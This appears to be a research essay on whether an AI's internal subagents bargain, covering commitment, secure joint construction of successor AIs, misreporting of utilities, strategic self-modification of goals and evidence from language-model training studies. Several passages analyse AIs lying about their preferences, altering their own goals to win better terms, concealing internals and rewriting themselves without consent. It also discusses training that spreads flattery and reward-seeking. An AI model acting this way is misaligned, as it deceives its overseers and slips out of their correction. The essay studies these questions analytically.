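The same can happen between subagents. Suppose two of them have ten weeks of computing time to divide. Either can start a fight, which wastes a fifth of the remaining time and gives the rest to the winner. This week each would have an even chance of winning, but from next week subagent 1 would win nine times in ten. If subagent 2 fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 8 = 4 weeks. If it waits, subagent 1 can expect 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48 of the last nine weeks by fighting and will not accept less. That leaves at most 2.52 of those weeks for subagent 2,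 or 3.52 weeks in total if it also gets all of this week, so it fights now. A binding promise to share the ten weeks equally would have given each of them 5. If subagent 1's chance of winning were going to rise only to 60%, subagent 2 could get up to 5.68 weeks by waiting, and the two could reach a deal without a binding promise.

### Rewriting the agent

One remedy is to remove the parties who could break the deal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, describes a procedure he calls secure joint construction, in which two AIs agree on the code of a joint successor, monitor its construction together, hand over all their resources to it and shut down. Dai credits the underlying idea to Tim Freeman, who proposed a way for one AI to prove to another what code it runs. The first AI agrees to let a new machine replace it, and both AIs watch the construction to check that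 the new machine runs the stated code.

Either AI might try to cheat by keeping its resources at the last step. Dai proposes writing the successor's code so that neither gains by cheating. If only one AI hands over its resources, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted. It carries out the joint plan only if both hand over their resources.

This makes a bargain enforceable without narrowing down its terms. Suppose each side submits a joint plan and a fallback, and the successor carries out the plan only if the two submissions match. Any outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself is then stable, because if one side deviates, the other's fallback can limit it to that guarantee. If two subagents are dividing a unit of computing time and neither can guarantee itself anything, every possible division is stable. Dai said the aim was to replace courts, not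 bargaining.

Within one agent, the equivalent would be a rewrite after which only the merged goal remains. The agent would have to be able to change its own code or training, and each subagent would have to be able to check the result. Checking is easy if the agent's code contains explicit utility functions, because the successor maximises w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ and each subagent can look for its own function and weight. Ngo's doubt about merging neural networks applies here too. Whatever amounts to a goal in a network may be spread over the same parameters that store everything else it has learned, so there may be no u₁ to copy. The subagents could train a successor on examples of choices they both accept, but many different goals fit any finite set of examples, so neither could be sure which one the successor had learned. The subagents also lack separate machines, so if one controls the rewriting,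 the other has to trust it, which the construction was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ngo thinks that how easily agents can merge depends more on whether their goals are legible than on whether they maximise expected utility. Companies can merge fairly easily because their goal is close to an explicit one, the value of their shares. Royal marriages could unite countries because the simple interests of the two families stood in for the complicated interests of their populations.

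Dai worries that this rewards simplification. Agents that can merge easily can form powerful coalitions, so others would be under pressure to adopt explicit utility functions before they understood what those functions should be. Ngo replies that few existing agents want simpler goals, so they have a reason to cooperate to reduce the pressure. If subagents do simplify their goals to merge, the agent could end up maximising a weighted sum of the simplified utility functions, and no weighting of the original ones would describe what it maximises.

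### Keeping deals without enforcement

A deal might also last because breaking it would leave the agent worse off than keeping it. *Coalitional agency* considers an agent whose later self is much more intelligent than the self that made a promise. One familiar reason to keep a promise is that the other party made the deal only because they foresaw that you would keep it. This reason fails if the earlier self was too unsophisticated to predict what the later self would do.

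Ngo suggests an argument from symmetry instead. If an agent breaks the commitments of its past self, nothing stops its future self from breaking the commitments it makes now. Every version of the agent benefits if all are loyal to their predecessors, so many agents might converge on keeping commitments. Ngo adds that an agent that has grown more capable can usually satisfy its old wishes easily, but concedes that the pressure to break a commitment could be huge if the earlier self was badly mistaken. He leaves open whether agents would converge in this way. The argument is also weaker for a subagent that expects to stay dominant, since it has little to fear from its successors.

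The psychiatrist George Ainslie has a more developed account of how people keep bargains with themselves. His *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* (2013) starts from evidence that people and other animals value a reward in inverse proportion to its delay. A reward worth V immediately is worth V/(1 + k × delay) when delayed, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can have a reward worth 60 or wait one more day for a reward worth 100. Ten days before the smaller reward is available, the two are worth 5.5 and 8.3, so the person plans to wait. When the smaller reward becomes available, they are worth 60 and 50, so the person takes the smaller one.

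*Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) describes three ways of dealing with such reversals, drawn from the economist Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s. A "spendthrift" does not notice the problem and changes plans at every step. A "precommitter" makes a plan once and is bound by it. A "thrift" cannot bind its later selves, so it chooses the best plan that they will carry out. Foresight does not always help the thrift. In one problem about when to collect an immediate reward, an agent that foresees its own weakness acts too early and does worse in the long run than one that does not foresee it. The subagent that forced a showdown because it expected worse terms later was in a similar position.

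In Ainslie's account, the thrift has something close to a binding contract, because the person treats each choice as a test case for later ones. Suppose the same choice comes up every three days, and the person expects to make the next three choices the same way as this one. Taking the smaller reward every time is worth 60 + 15 + 8.6 + 6 = 89.6 today, and waiting every time is worth 50 + 20 + 12.5 + 9.1 = 91.6, so the person waits. Even without an outside enforcer, the person has a reason not to lapse, because a lapse lowers their expectation of waiting in future.

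The agreement's weak point is deciding which choices count as precedents. If the person can take the smaller reward today and still wait on the other three occasions, the total is 101.6, more than under either consistent policy. The person therefore has a reason to look for an excuse, such as "today is special". A known final choice also weakens the agreement, because it sets no precedent. If the person expects to give in then, waiting on the occasion before it no longer protects any later cooperation, and the same reasoning can undo each earlier choice in turn.

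Ainslie cites experiments in which people chose the larger, later reward more often after someone pointed out that their current choice might predict their future ones. The effect was smaller than when their first choice was binding for the whole series, so precedent seems to partially substitute for enforcement. Precedent is also fragile. A recovering alcoholic who notices themselves procrastinating about something unrelated may take it as a sign of weak will and become less confident of staying sober. After enough lapses, a person may no longer believe any promise they make to themselves.

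Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* models self-control as depending on a reputation that people have with themselves. People remember their actions better than their motives, so they infer the strength of their will from what they did. An agent with a perfect record of its own motives would learn nothing from a lapse, so it would lose this reason to avoid one. The transparency that would help subagents verify a contract could therefore weaken one of the mechanisms that might replace contracts.

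### What a false report can gain

Ngo points out that in general the only way to find out another agent's utilities is to ask, and it may lie. When two subagents divide a unit of computing time, suppose each one's true utility is 10 times the square root of its share, and neither gets anything without a deal. If subagent 1 claims that its utility is 10 times its share, the Nash solution gives it two thirds of the time, as it would if the claim were true. The table shows the true utilities from each pair of reports.

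| | Subagent 2 is honest | Subagent 2 claims linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 is honest | (7.07, 7.07) | (5.77, 8.16) |
| Subagent 1 claims linear utility | (8.16, 5.77) | (7.07, 7.07) |

Each subagent does better by claiming linear utility, whatever the other does. When both do so, the split returns to one half.

The lie works because the Nash solution gives less to a more risk-averse party. With a square-root utility, half of the possible utility comes from the first quarter of the computing time, so a subagent that holds out for more risks a large loss for a small gain. A subagent that claims linear utility is pretending to be indifferent to risk. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reviews proofs that a bargainer gains when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, under either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution,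 a lone liar would get 62% of the computing time. Under the equal-weight sum, a subagent could gain just by reporting larger numbers, as Pivato warned. If it multiplied its reported utility by ten, it would get 99% of the computing time.

Sometimes the incentive is reversed. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can help a party when an agreement might leave it worse off than no deal. Suppose two subagents are negotiating the odds of a lottery in which the winner gains 10 and the loser ends up 2 below the disagreement point. If both are indifferent to risk, the Nash solution gives each an even chance. If subagent 1 instead values losing at −4, its chance of winning rises to 56%, because it needs better odds before it will take part. A subagent negotiating this lottery would therefore want to exaggerate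 its fear of losing.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining "highly fragile" because it can fail when one bargainer is more risk-averse than another almost everywhere but not everywhere. Osborne found that in a war of attrition, where each side waits for the other to give in, a party may want to seem more risk-averse than it is. So whether a subagent would overstate or understate its risk aversion depends on the form of the bargain.

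The return to an equal split cancels the effect of lying only because the two subagents were alike to begin with. In an example from Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, honest reports give the more risk-averse party a third of the goods and the other party two thirds. The second party's utility is already linear in its share, so only the first can gain by lying, and its lie leads to an equal split. When there is a single resource and each party must report either risk aversion or indifference to risk, the Nash solution always ends in equal division. The outcome is then unique, but only because the subagents' true attitudes to risk no longer affect it.

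*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) considers bargaining over several goods. If both parties misreport their utilities, one stable result is the allocation they would reach by trading at market prices from equal budgets, though there may be others. When one subagent gave two thirds of its weight to computing time and the other gave two thirds to memory, the Nash solution gave each 80% of the resource it valued more, as would trading from equal budgets.

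Gómez sees no reason why a party willing to lie should claim only to be risk-averse or indifferent to risk. If parties can also claim to be risk-seeking, many outcomes are stable. The Nash solution always gives a party at least half of the highest utility it says it could get, so a subagent that reports reaching half of its maximum only at a share of 0.7 is in effect demanding 0.7. In Gómez's model, a coin toss gives everything to one side if the reports are incompatible. When two subagents divide a unit of computing time under this rule, any share from a quarter to three quarters can be stable, and whichever subagent can commit to its report first can claim nearly three quarters.

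False reports do lasting harm if the subagents merge based on them. Suppose only subagent 1 lies and gets two thirds of the computing time, and the merged agent then maximises the weighted sum of reported utilities that fits this split. If the supply of computing time doubles, the agent gives all the extra time to subagent 1, because it believes that subagent 1 values each additional unit as much as the last. Subagent 2's share falls from a third to a sixth. If both lied, they would split the original supply equally, just as they would if both were honest, but the merged agent would be indifferent between all divisions, as in Ngo's cake example.

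Private information also weakens the claim that subagents will reach the Pareto frontier. A critic of *Why Not Subagents?* cited a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite, which shows that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation cannot always complete worthwhile trades. If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, even the best voluntary procedure without a subsidy completes a trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. A contract that revealed private information only under agreed conditions might avoid this problem, but the critic expected such contracts to require a lot of resources. Procedures such as "I cut, you choose" don't require anyone to report private information, but they work only for some kinds of problem.

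### Changing preferences to bargain better

Checking a subagent's current utility function would expose a false report but would not stop the subagent from making the report true. Ngo gives the example of an agent that demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. The claim may start as a bluff, but if the other side insists on inspecting the agent's code, the agent can modify itself so that it really does get angry. Secure joint construction would then certify the change.

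When the two subagents divide a unit of computing time, subagent 1 could gain by replacing its square-root utility with a linear one. It would then get two thirds of the time, worth 8.16 by its original utility instead of 7.07. Subagent 2 has the same reason to change. If both do, they split the time equally again, but neither has its original preferences, and a merger with equal weights would be indifferent between all divisions, a final goal that neither subagent originally wanted.

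Dai replied that the parties should base the merger on each side's original utility function, which they could infer from historical records and from how each AI was trained. A superintelligent AI could probably guess another's real goals well, so lying would be a much less serious problem. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent opponent can put as much effort into deception as the first puts into detecting it. Records from before the AI became capable are harder to fake, but an observer would still struggle to tell a sincere change of goals from a growing ability to hide them.

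Another suggestion in the same exchange was that AIs could develop a way to reveal their internals only if the other side did the same. The precedent was the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union are said to have left some of each other's spies in place so that, if a warning system gave a false alarm, the spies could report that no attack was under way.

Even with perfect records, Dai's approach requires choosing which date's preferences count as the original ones. An early date protects the bargain against strategic changes, but it also binds a subagent to a goal it no longer has, even if it changed its mind sincerely.

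### Whether one mind's parts can hide anything from each other

One reason to doubt that subagents can hide their preferences from each other is that they are not separate people. They may share memory, inputs and, in a neural network, many parameters. If a subagent is only a way of describing the agent's behaviour, it has no private utility function to misreport, because its utilities are whatever best explains that behaviour. On this view, dishonesty is a problem for bargaining between AIs but mostly not for bargaining within one.

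Subagents may be able to conceal information from one another, because information can be present in a mind without being available to all of it. People often can't say how much they want something until they have to choose. Ainslie describes a brain-imaging experiment in which Luo and colleagues first found pairs of rewards, one smaller and sooner and the other larger and later, between which each participant was indifferent. When participants responded to the rewards one at a time, their brains' reward centres were less active for the later rewards, although they were still indifferent when they had to choose. Ainslie calls the imaging evidence rudimentary, but this result suggests that a whole agent's choices need not match the separate valuations that go into them.

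Once two subagents have made a deal, the agent's behaviour can hide their individual utility functions, because different combinations of utilities and bargaining terms can produce the same choices. To find out how risk-averse subagent 1 is, subagent 2 would have to see it choose between lotteries on its own. Subagents could also misrepresent their utilities without planning to deceive. If training strengthened whichever dispositions held out for more, they could come to act as though they had linear utility. Subagents that amount to broad worldviews, each with its own concepts, seem more likely to misread one another than subagents that differ only in how they rank a few simple outcomes.

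### How the goal changes when deals can be broken

Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, compare how couples bargain under three degrees of commitment. With full commitment, each partner's weight in the couple's decisions stays fixed whatever happens to either of them. With limited commitment, the weights change only when one partner would otherwise be better off leaving, and the new weights last until that happens again. With no commitment, the partners bargain afresh in each period, so the weights depend only on their current alternatives.

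The same comparison applies to two subagents that divide a unit of computing time in each of four periods. Suppose that without a deal, subagent 2 always gets nothing, while subagent 1 gets an amount that rises and then drops to zero. With no commitment, they use the Nash solution in each period. With limited commitment, subagent 1 gets just enough to keep it from leaving.

| Subagent 1's utility without a deal | Its share: full commitment | Limited commitment | No commitment |
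|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 0 again | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Subagent 1 is no stronger in the last period than at the start. It keeps the gain from its period of strength under limited commitment but loses that gain under no commitment.

Theloudis and colleagues tested the three cases using two decades of data on married couples in the United States. When one partner's wages rose unexpectedly, that partner tended to work less and the other more, as if the first had gained bargaining power, and wage changes from several periods earlier still had an effect. Across the whole sample, this pattern fits limited commitment and contradicts the other two cases, although many individual couples behaved as if fully committed. Couples have marriage law, shared property and the threat of divorce to support their agreements. It is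 unclear what would support agreements between subagents, so their commitment could be weaker.

If an AI's subagents cannot bind themselves, the disagreement point and the bargaining rule set new weights each time the balance of power changes. Two such AIs with different histories would act alike once their subagents had the same preferences and the same current power, and a single AI could act on different goals in different years. An observer would therefore learn more from measuring the subagents' current power than from recovering the terms of their first deal. A subagent with a temporary advantage would also have a reason to rewrite the agent before the advantage ended, if it could do so without the other's consent. It could then make permanent a share of 0.87 that would otherwise have fallen back to 0.50.

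## Whether trained AI systems contain subagents that bargain

Contracts, threats and broken promises are possible only if an AI has subagents that can make deals. This assumption contains three claims. The weakest is that the AI's behaviour can be described as that of a set of subagents. This is true of almost any agent, because a committee whose members can each veto a change can reproduce any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. A stronger claim is that parts of the AI's neural network have their own goals. The strongest is that these parts negotiate, so that what each would get without a deal affects what the AI pursues. Much of the evidence supports only one of these claims, and a system could easily have parts with different goals that never bargain.

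### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo give the most developed mathematical account of subagents inside a neural network, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, because a language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. They interpret a high probability as a sign that the agent favours that outcome, and define a subagent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of its probability for that outcome. They chose the logarithm because a language model's basic training raises the log-probability of the text in its data.

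To combine subagents, they take a weighted geometric average:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Summing the subagents' weighted utilities and converting the total back into probabilities gives the same result. The last layer of most networks does something similar when it sums contributions to each outcome's score and converts the scores into probabilities. Any way of writing those scores as a sum therefore counts as a combination of subagents.

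A subagent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own. With only two outcomes, the subagents cannot all gain. Suppose the outcomes are pepperoni and mushroom, a subagent gives pepperoni the probability x, and the combined agent gives it the probability p. The subagent's gain is then (p − x) × ln(x/(1 − x)). If it favours pepperoni, the logarithm is positive, so it gains only if the combined agent is even more likely to choose pepperoni than it would be alone. But a geometric average of two different subagents always lies between them. With equal weights, the results are:

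| Subagent 1's probability of pepperoni | Subagent 2's probability of pepperoni | Combined probability | Gain of subagent 1 | Gain of subagent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.79 | −0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.42 | −0.42 |

When both favour pepperoni, the one that favours it less gains at the other's expense. When they favour different toppings, both lose.

With three or more outcomes, all the subagents can gain. Suppose subagent 1 gives sausage a probability of 0.90, pepperoni 0.09 and mushroom 0.01, while subagent 2 gives sausage 0.90, pepperoni 0.01 and mushroom 0.09. With equal weights, the combined agent chooses sausage with a probability of about 0.94 and each of the others with about 0.03. Both subagents gain 0.04, because each accepts a lower probability of its second choice in return for a higher probability of their shared favourite. A shared favourite doesn't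 guarantee a gain, though. If the probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead, both would lose about 0.07.

An ordinary weighted average of the probabilities works less well. It is equivalent to picking a subagent at random and letting it decide, and Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that it can never benefit one subagent without harming another. In the sausage example, it leaves the probability of sausage at 0.90 and each subagent 0.09 worse off. They also prove that some groups are incompatible even under the geometric average, because every choice of weights leaves at least one member worse off.

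Another of their theorems is that a subagent can gain from joining another while one of its own parts loses. Suppose subagent 1 in the sausage example is an equal combination of two parts, one that chooses mushroom 0.1% of the time and one that chooses it 9% of the time. When subagent 1 joins subagent 2, it gains 0.04 and the part that tolerates mushroom gains 0.25, but the part that avoids mushroom loses 0.07. A deal that benefits both subagents can therefore give a part of one of them a reason to resist.

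These results depend on a demanding disagreement point. Each subagent compares the combined agent with having the whole agent to itself, which they cannot both have. If the fallback were instead a random choice of which subagent decides, the pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would both gain, because both favour pepperoni and the geometric average gives it a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.75 under the random choice. The theory also takes the weights as given. In the sausage example, both subagents gain at any weights between 1:2 and 2:1, and the definition of a gain does not select one ratio from that range. The theory identifies which coalitions every member would accept, but it does not model bargaining over the terms.

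### One behaviour, many possible coalitions

The same behaviour also fits many different sets of subagents. An agent that chooses pepperoni half the time could be an equal combination of subagents that choose it with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, or of 0.99 and 0.01. The weights could also be unequal, with one third on a subagent at 0.8 and two thirds on a subagent at 1/3. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents, with any weights chosen in advance, provided at least two of the weights are above zero. Even if researchers correctly identified a few of the subagents, many possibilities for the rest would remain.

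The choice of split affects how much conflict the agent seems to contain. Each subagent loses 0.42 by being part of the whole in the 0.8 and 0.2 version, and 2.25 in the 0.99 and 0.01 version. Observing which toppings the agent chooses can't show which version is right, so it can't show how strong an incentive the subagents have to leave the coalition.

The paper applies its theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. After developers train a model to have a good trait, users can sometimes bring out the opposite trait more easily. Lee, Kondor and Ngo show that if a helpful persona gains weight while the model's overall behaviour stays close to what it was, some opposed persona must gain weight too. This follows from the assumption that overall behaviour barely changes, which means something must offset the helpful persona's extra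 weight. The proof doesn't require any subagent to resist another.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo present their results as a mathematical baseline, not a discovery about any particular model. The subagents in their theorems need not be "human-interpretable or mechanistically identifiable" inside a trained network. Their work therefore supports the claim that a model can be described in terms of subagents, but leaves the two stronger claims open.

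### How consistent language models' preferences are

If a model contained conflicting subagents that had not reached a settlement, its choices might show gaps or cycles. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models for inconsistency. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the descriptions in both orders.

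To turn the answers into utilities, they used a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. The further apart two averages are, relative to the random variation, the more reliably the model picks the better outcome. Larger models fitted this pattern better:

- They chose more decisively and gave more consistent answers when the framing changed.
- In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. An agent that answered at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible ways to answer three questions are cycles.
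- Their utilities for lotteries were closer to the probability-weighted averages of the utilities of the prizes, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves.
- When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This makes it less likely that the utilities are only a convenient summary of the models' answers.

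The results count against the view that large models are like committees whose votes produce cyclic preferences. They are weaker evidence that preference gaps have disappeared. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as one proxy for completeness, but an agent that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report that it prefers neither. Finding a gap requires something like the coupon test from the pizza example. Averaging over both orders of the options causes a related problem, because a model that always picks the first option would produce a 50:50 split, which looks the same as indifference.

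Conflict can also persist in an agent whose most frequent answers are consistent. Suppose two subagents have different rankings, and subagent 1 gives the answer 60% of the time while subagent 2 gives it the other 40%. The most frequent answers always match subagent 1's ranking, so they never form a cycle. Such an agent would look indecisive wherever its subagents disagreed. Larger models are more decisive, which suggests that they have less of this kind of conflict or that one subagent has come to dominate.

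Some other findings suggest that conflict remains. When Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare quantities of different goods, its choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. One could describe this as two subagents, one answering questions about principles and the other making comparisons, but a failure to connect the two kinds of question explains it equally well. GPT-4o also discounted delayed rewards hyperbolically, as people do in Ainslie's account, and this pattern fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Such discounting gives an agent's earlier and later selves something to bargain about, but doesn't show that they bargain.

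The utilities of different models also grew more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. If those utilities had been settled by internal bargains that were highly sensitive to small differences in history, we might have expected models from different companies to diverge. The evidence is not decisive, because similar data could give different models similar subagents with similar influence. But it suggests that any effect of history on these stated preferences is smaller than the effect of what the models have in common.

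A model that answers a questionnaire consistently may not be consistent in other situations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the parts of a model had merged under one general contract, a change to its priorities in one context should show up in others. A narrow change looks more like a separate habit that only some situations activate. This is compatible with the questionnaire results, since a series of two-option questions is itself a narrow context. Together, the findings suggest that a model can have something close to a utility function for stated preferences without acting on it everywhere.

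### Training can select traits without a negotiation

A collection of habits can become more unified without any of them making a deal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Any trait that tends to appear in those responses spreads with them, even if the reward has nothing to do with the trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. When each response keeps the same trait score throughout training, the equation is

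change in the average level of a trait = Cov(ω, s),

where s measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that response. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to become more likely. For example, suppose 20% of a model's responses flatter the user. If a training step multiplies the probability of those responses by 1.2 and of all others by 0.95, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, and flattery rises to 24%.

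Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each training question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied across runs from 10% to 90%. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The covariances closely matched the measured change. One explanation for the models' behavior is that following the suggestion often led to the right answer, so training strengthened the habit. This is simpler than the account that someone who saw only the final model might give, in which a truthful subagent had conceded to one that wants to please users.

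Lee, Kondor and Ngo show that a subagent gains from joining a coalition exactly when its utility for each outcome covaries positively with the factor by which the coalition changes that outcome's probability. If we replace "utility" with "trait" and "coalition" with "training step", this becomes the condition under which a trait spreads in the closely related Price equation. A good fit to the formula therefore cannot show whether a subagent is benefiting from a merger or a habit just happens to go along with reward.

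Other models of training predict how quickly a behaviour will spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning begins, and how much better than average the responses that contain it score. In each training batch, the behaviour gains weight in proportion to the product of these two measurements. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of responses, its log-odds then change at a rate proportional to π(1 − π). The log-odds of a behaviour that appears in half of the responses therefore change about 25 times as fast as those of an equally advantageous one that appears in 1% of them. The report compares predictions of this kind with the actual gains across 318 training runs, using a constant fitted to only one of them.

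Ngo expected goals that gain influence early to keep it. The π(1 − π) rule has the same effect without any subagent defending its goal, so if two AIs received the same rewards but ended up with different goals because of their histories, this would not be evidence that their subagents had bargained. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also studies such "rich-get-richer" dynamics and how they depend on a model's starting point.

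Selection and bargaining differ more in how they treat a minority goal. Under selection, if one of two strategies earns slightly more reward than the other in every situation, its odds keep growing and the other eventually disappears. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies this kind of collapse in models that learn to reason, derives similar dynamics, in which a way of solving a problem gains probability when it is more advantageous than the average and loses probability when it is less so. By contrast, a Nash bargain between two subagents would usually leave each with something.

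However, selection can preserve more than one strategy. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning can direct different problems to different strategies that the model learned in pretraining. The result can look like subagents dividing responsibilities, although each strategy has survived because it works on certain problems. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how selection can teach an agent to make trade-offs. Developers run many instances of a model, keep those whose actions earn rewards and drop the rest. This process depends only on how often each action earns a reward in each situation. If evaluators reward finishing a task in some situations and holding back in others, the surviving instances will seem to balance two goals, although the balance comes from what the evaluators chose to reward.

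### How one broad goal can replace many narrow ones

Selection could also explain consolidation. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

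Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind of task benefits from 100 updates, whereas a strategy of working out what will earn reward can benefit from all 10,000. The broad strategy can therefore overtake the narrow habits even if it starts out much rarer. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a toy model, where more diverse training can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. On logarithmic scales of initial rarity and training diversity, the boundary between reward-seeking winning and narrow habits winning is roughly a straight line. The outcome would be an agent with one dominant goal, as in the argument that subagents agree by contract to act as a single maximiser, but no such agreement would be needed.

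Ngo describes a related change, value systematisation, in which an agent comes to see several narrow goals as special cases of a broader, simpler one, much as a new scientific theory can absorb older rules of thumb. For example, an assistant might first learn not to invent references, hide its mistakes or exaggerate its abilities. It might later treat all three as cases of avoiding deception, then apply that goal to situations that none of the original rules covered.

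In a bargain, a narrow goal keeps a share of influence that depends on its bargaining position, whereas under systematisation it keeps only what follows from the broader goal, regardless of its earlier influence. If the assistant had also learned to praise users' work, and praise sometimes required exaggeration, the broader goal might remove that habit. *Coalitional agency* tries to combine the two processes by treating the drive towards systematic goals as one party to the bargain. That makes the theory more flexible but harder to test, because bargaining could then produce either a compromise or a complete takeover.

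The bargaining model also needs an explanation of how training turns simple habits into parties that can understand and accept an offer. A habit of following suggestions doesn't include beliefs about what would happen if bargaining failed. If training does produce parts with beliefs and plans, the difficult questions about how goals form apply to each part, and the bargaining model doesn't answer them.

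### A training method with bargaining built in

Engineers have built bargaining into some AI training. When a single network learns several tasks, a change that improves one task may harm another. Each task's gradient gives the small change to the network's parameters that would help that task most, and how large the effect would be. Engineers usually combine the gradients by a rule of thumb, such as adding them up. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) presents Nash-MTL, a method that instead sets each training step by calculating the Nash solution among the tasks.

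A task's utility from a step is the rate at which the step improves that task, and the disagreement point is leaving the network unchanged. The solution is a weighted sum of the tasks' gradients, where each task's weight is one divided by its utility, as in Nash's proof.

Suppose a network has only two parameters. Task 1's gradient, the direction in which it improves fastest, is (3, 0), and task 2's is (−0.8, 0.6). Task 1's gradient is three times as long, and the two point in largely opposite directions. Adding them gives (2.2, 0.6), which makes task 2 worse, since −0.8 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = −1.4. The Nash solution gives task 2 three times the weight of task 1, which produces the step (0.45, 1.34). Both tasks then improve, each at 32% of the fastest rate possible for a step of that size. The step would stay the same if task 1's performance were measured in different units that made its gradient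 ten times as long.

Navon and colleagues prove that the method converges under certain assumptions, and report that it achieved the best results at the time on several benchmarks. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) extends it to unequal parties with the weighted Nash rule, which lets engineers give different influence to a main task and to the auxiliary tasks added to help with it. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies the idea to a network made up of many smaller networks, called experts. The experts being merged are the players, and a vector for each one takes the place of a task's gradient in Nash-MTL.

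In these systems, the disagreement point and bargaining rule are written in code, so nobody has to infer them from behaviour, and the parties are identifiable. But a program outside the network does all the bargaining. No task can refuse a step, misreport its gradient or threaten another task, and the trained network need not contain anything that represents the tasks' interests. The task weights also change between steps as the gradients change, so training doesn't follow a single weighted sum that the finished network could inherit. Nash-MTL shows that a bargain can shape a network, but it gives no reason to expect bargaining in networks whose engineers didn't program it.

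### What would distinguish bargaining from selection

The clearest difference between bargaining and selection is that a disagreement point affects a bargain even if the parties always agree, whereas selection acts only on behaviour that occurs and earns a reward. When two subagents divided a unit of computing time, raising subagent 1's fallback from 0 to 5 increased its share under the Nash solution from 0.50 to 0.71. If selection alone had produced the division, the share would have stayed at 0.50, because the fallback was never used.

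Researchers could test this with two copies of a model that has two conflicting goals. They would teach each copy to favour a different goal in cases of deadlock, then train both on tasks where deadlock never occurs and the rewards are identical. If the resulting compromises differed in the direction of the defaults, that would be evidence of bargaining. The main difficulty is that teaching a default also changes how common each behaviour is at the start, which affects what training selects. Researchers would have to match the copies' initial behaviour before training them on the tasks. They would also need to rule out imitation, because a model trained on text about human negotiations may reproduce their patterns without containing subagents that bargain.

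Another test needs no access to training. In Jenny's case, bargaining between her two moral theories led to coin tosses when two choices were settled separately, but to traded concessions when they were settled together. An agent with one fixed utility function, or one that runs on separate habits, has no such reason to change its answer to one question when someone adds an unrelated one. Researchers could first measure how much each choice matters to each of a model's apparent goals, then present the choices in pairs. Bargaining subagents should concede choices that matter little to them in return for ones that matter more. Other changes in the model's answers would show only that it is sensitive to context.

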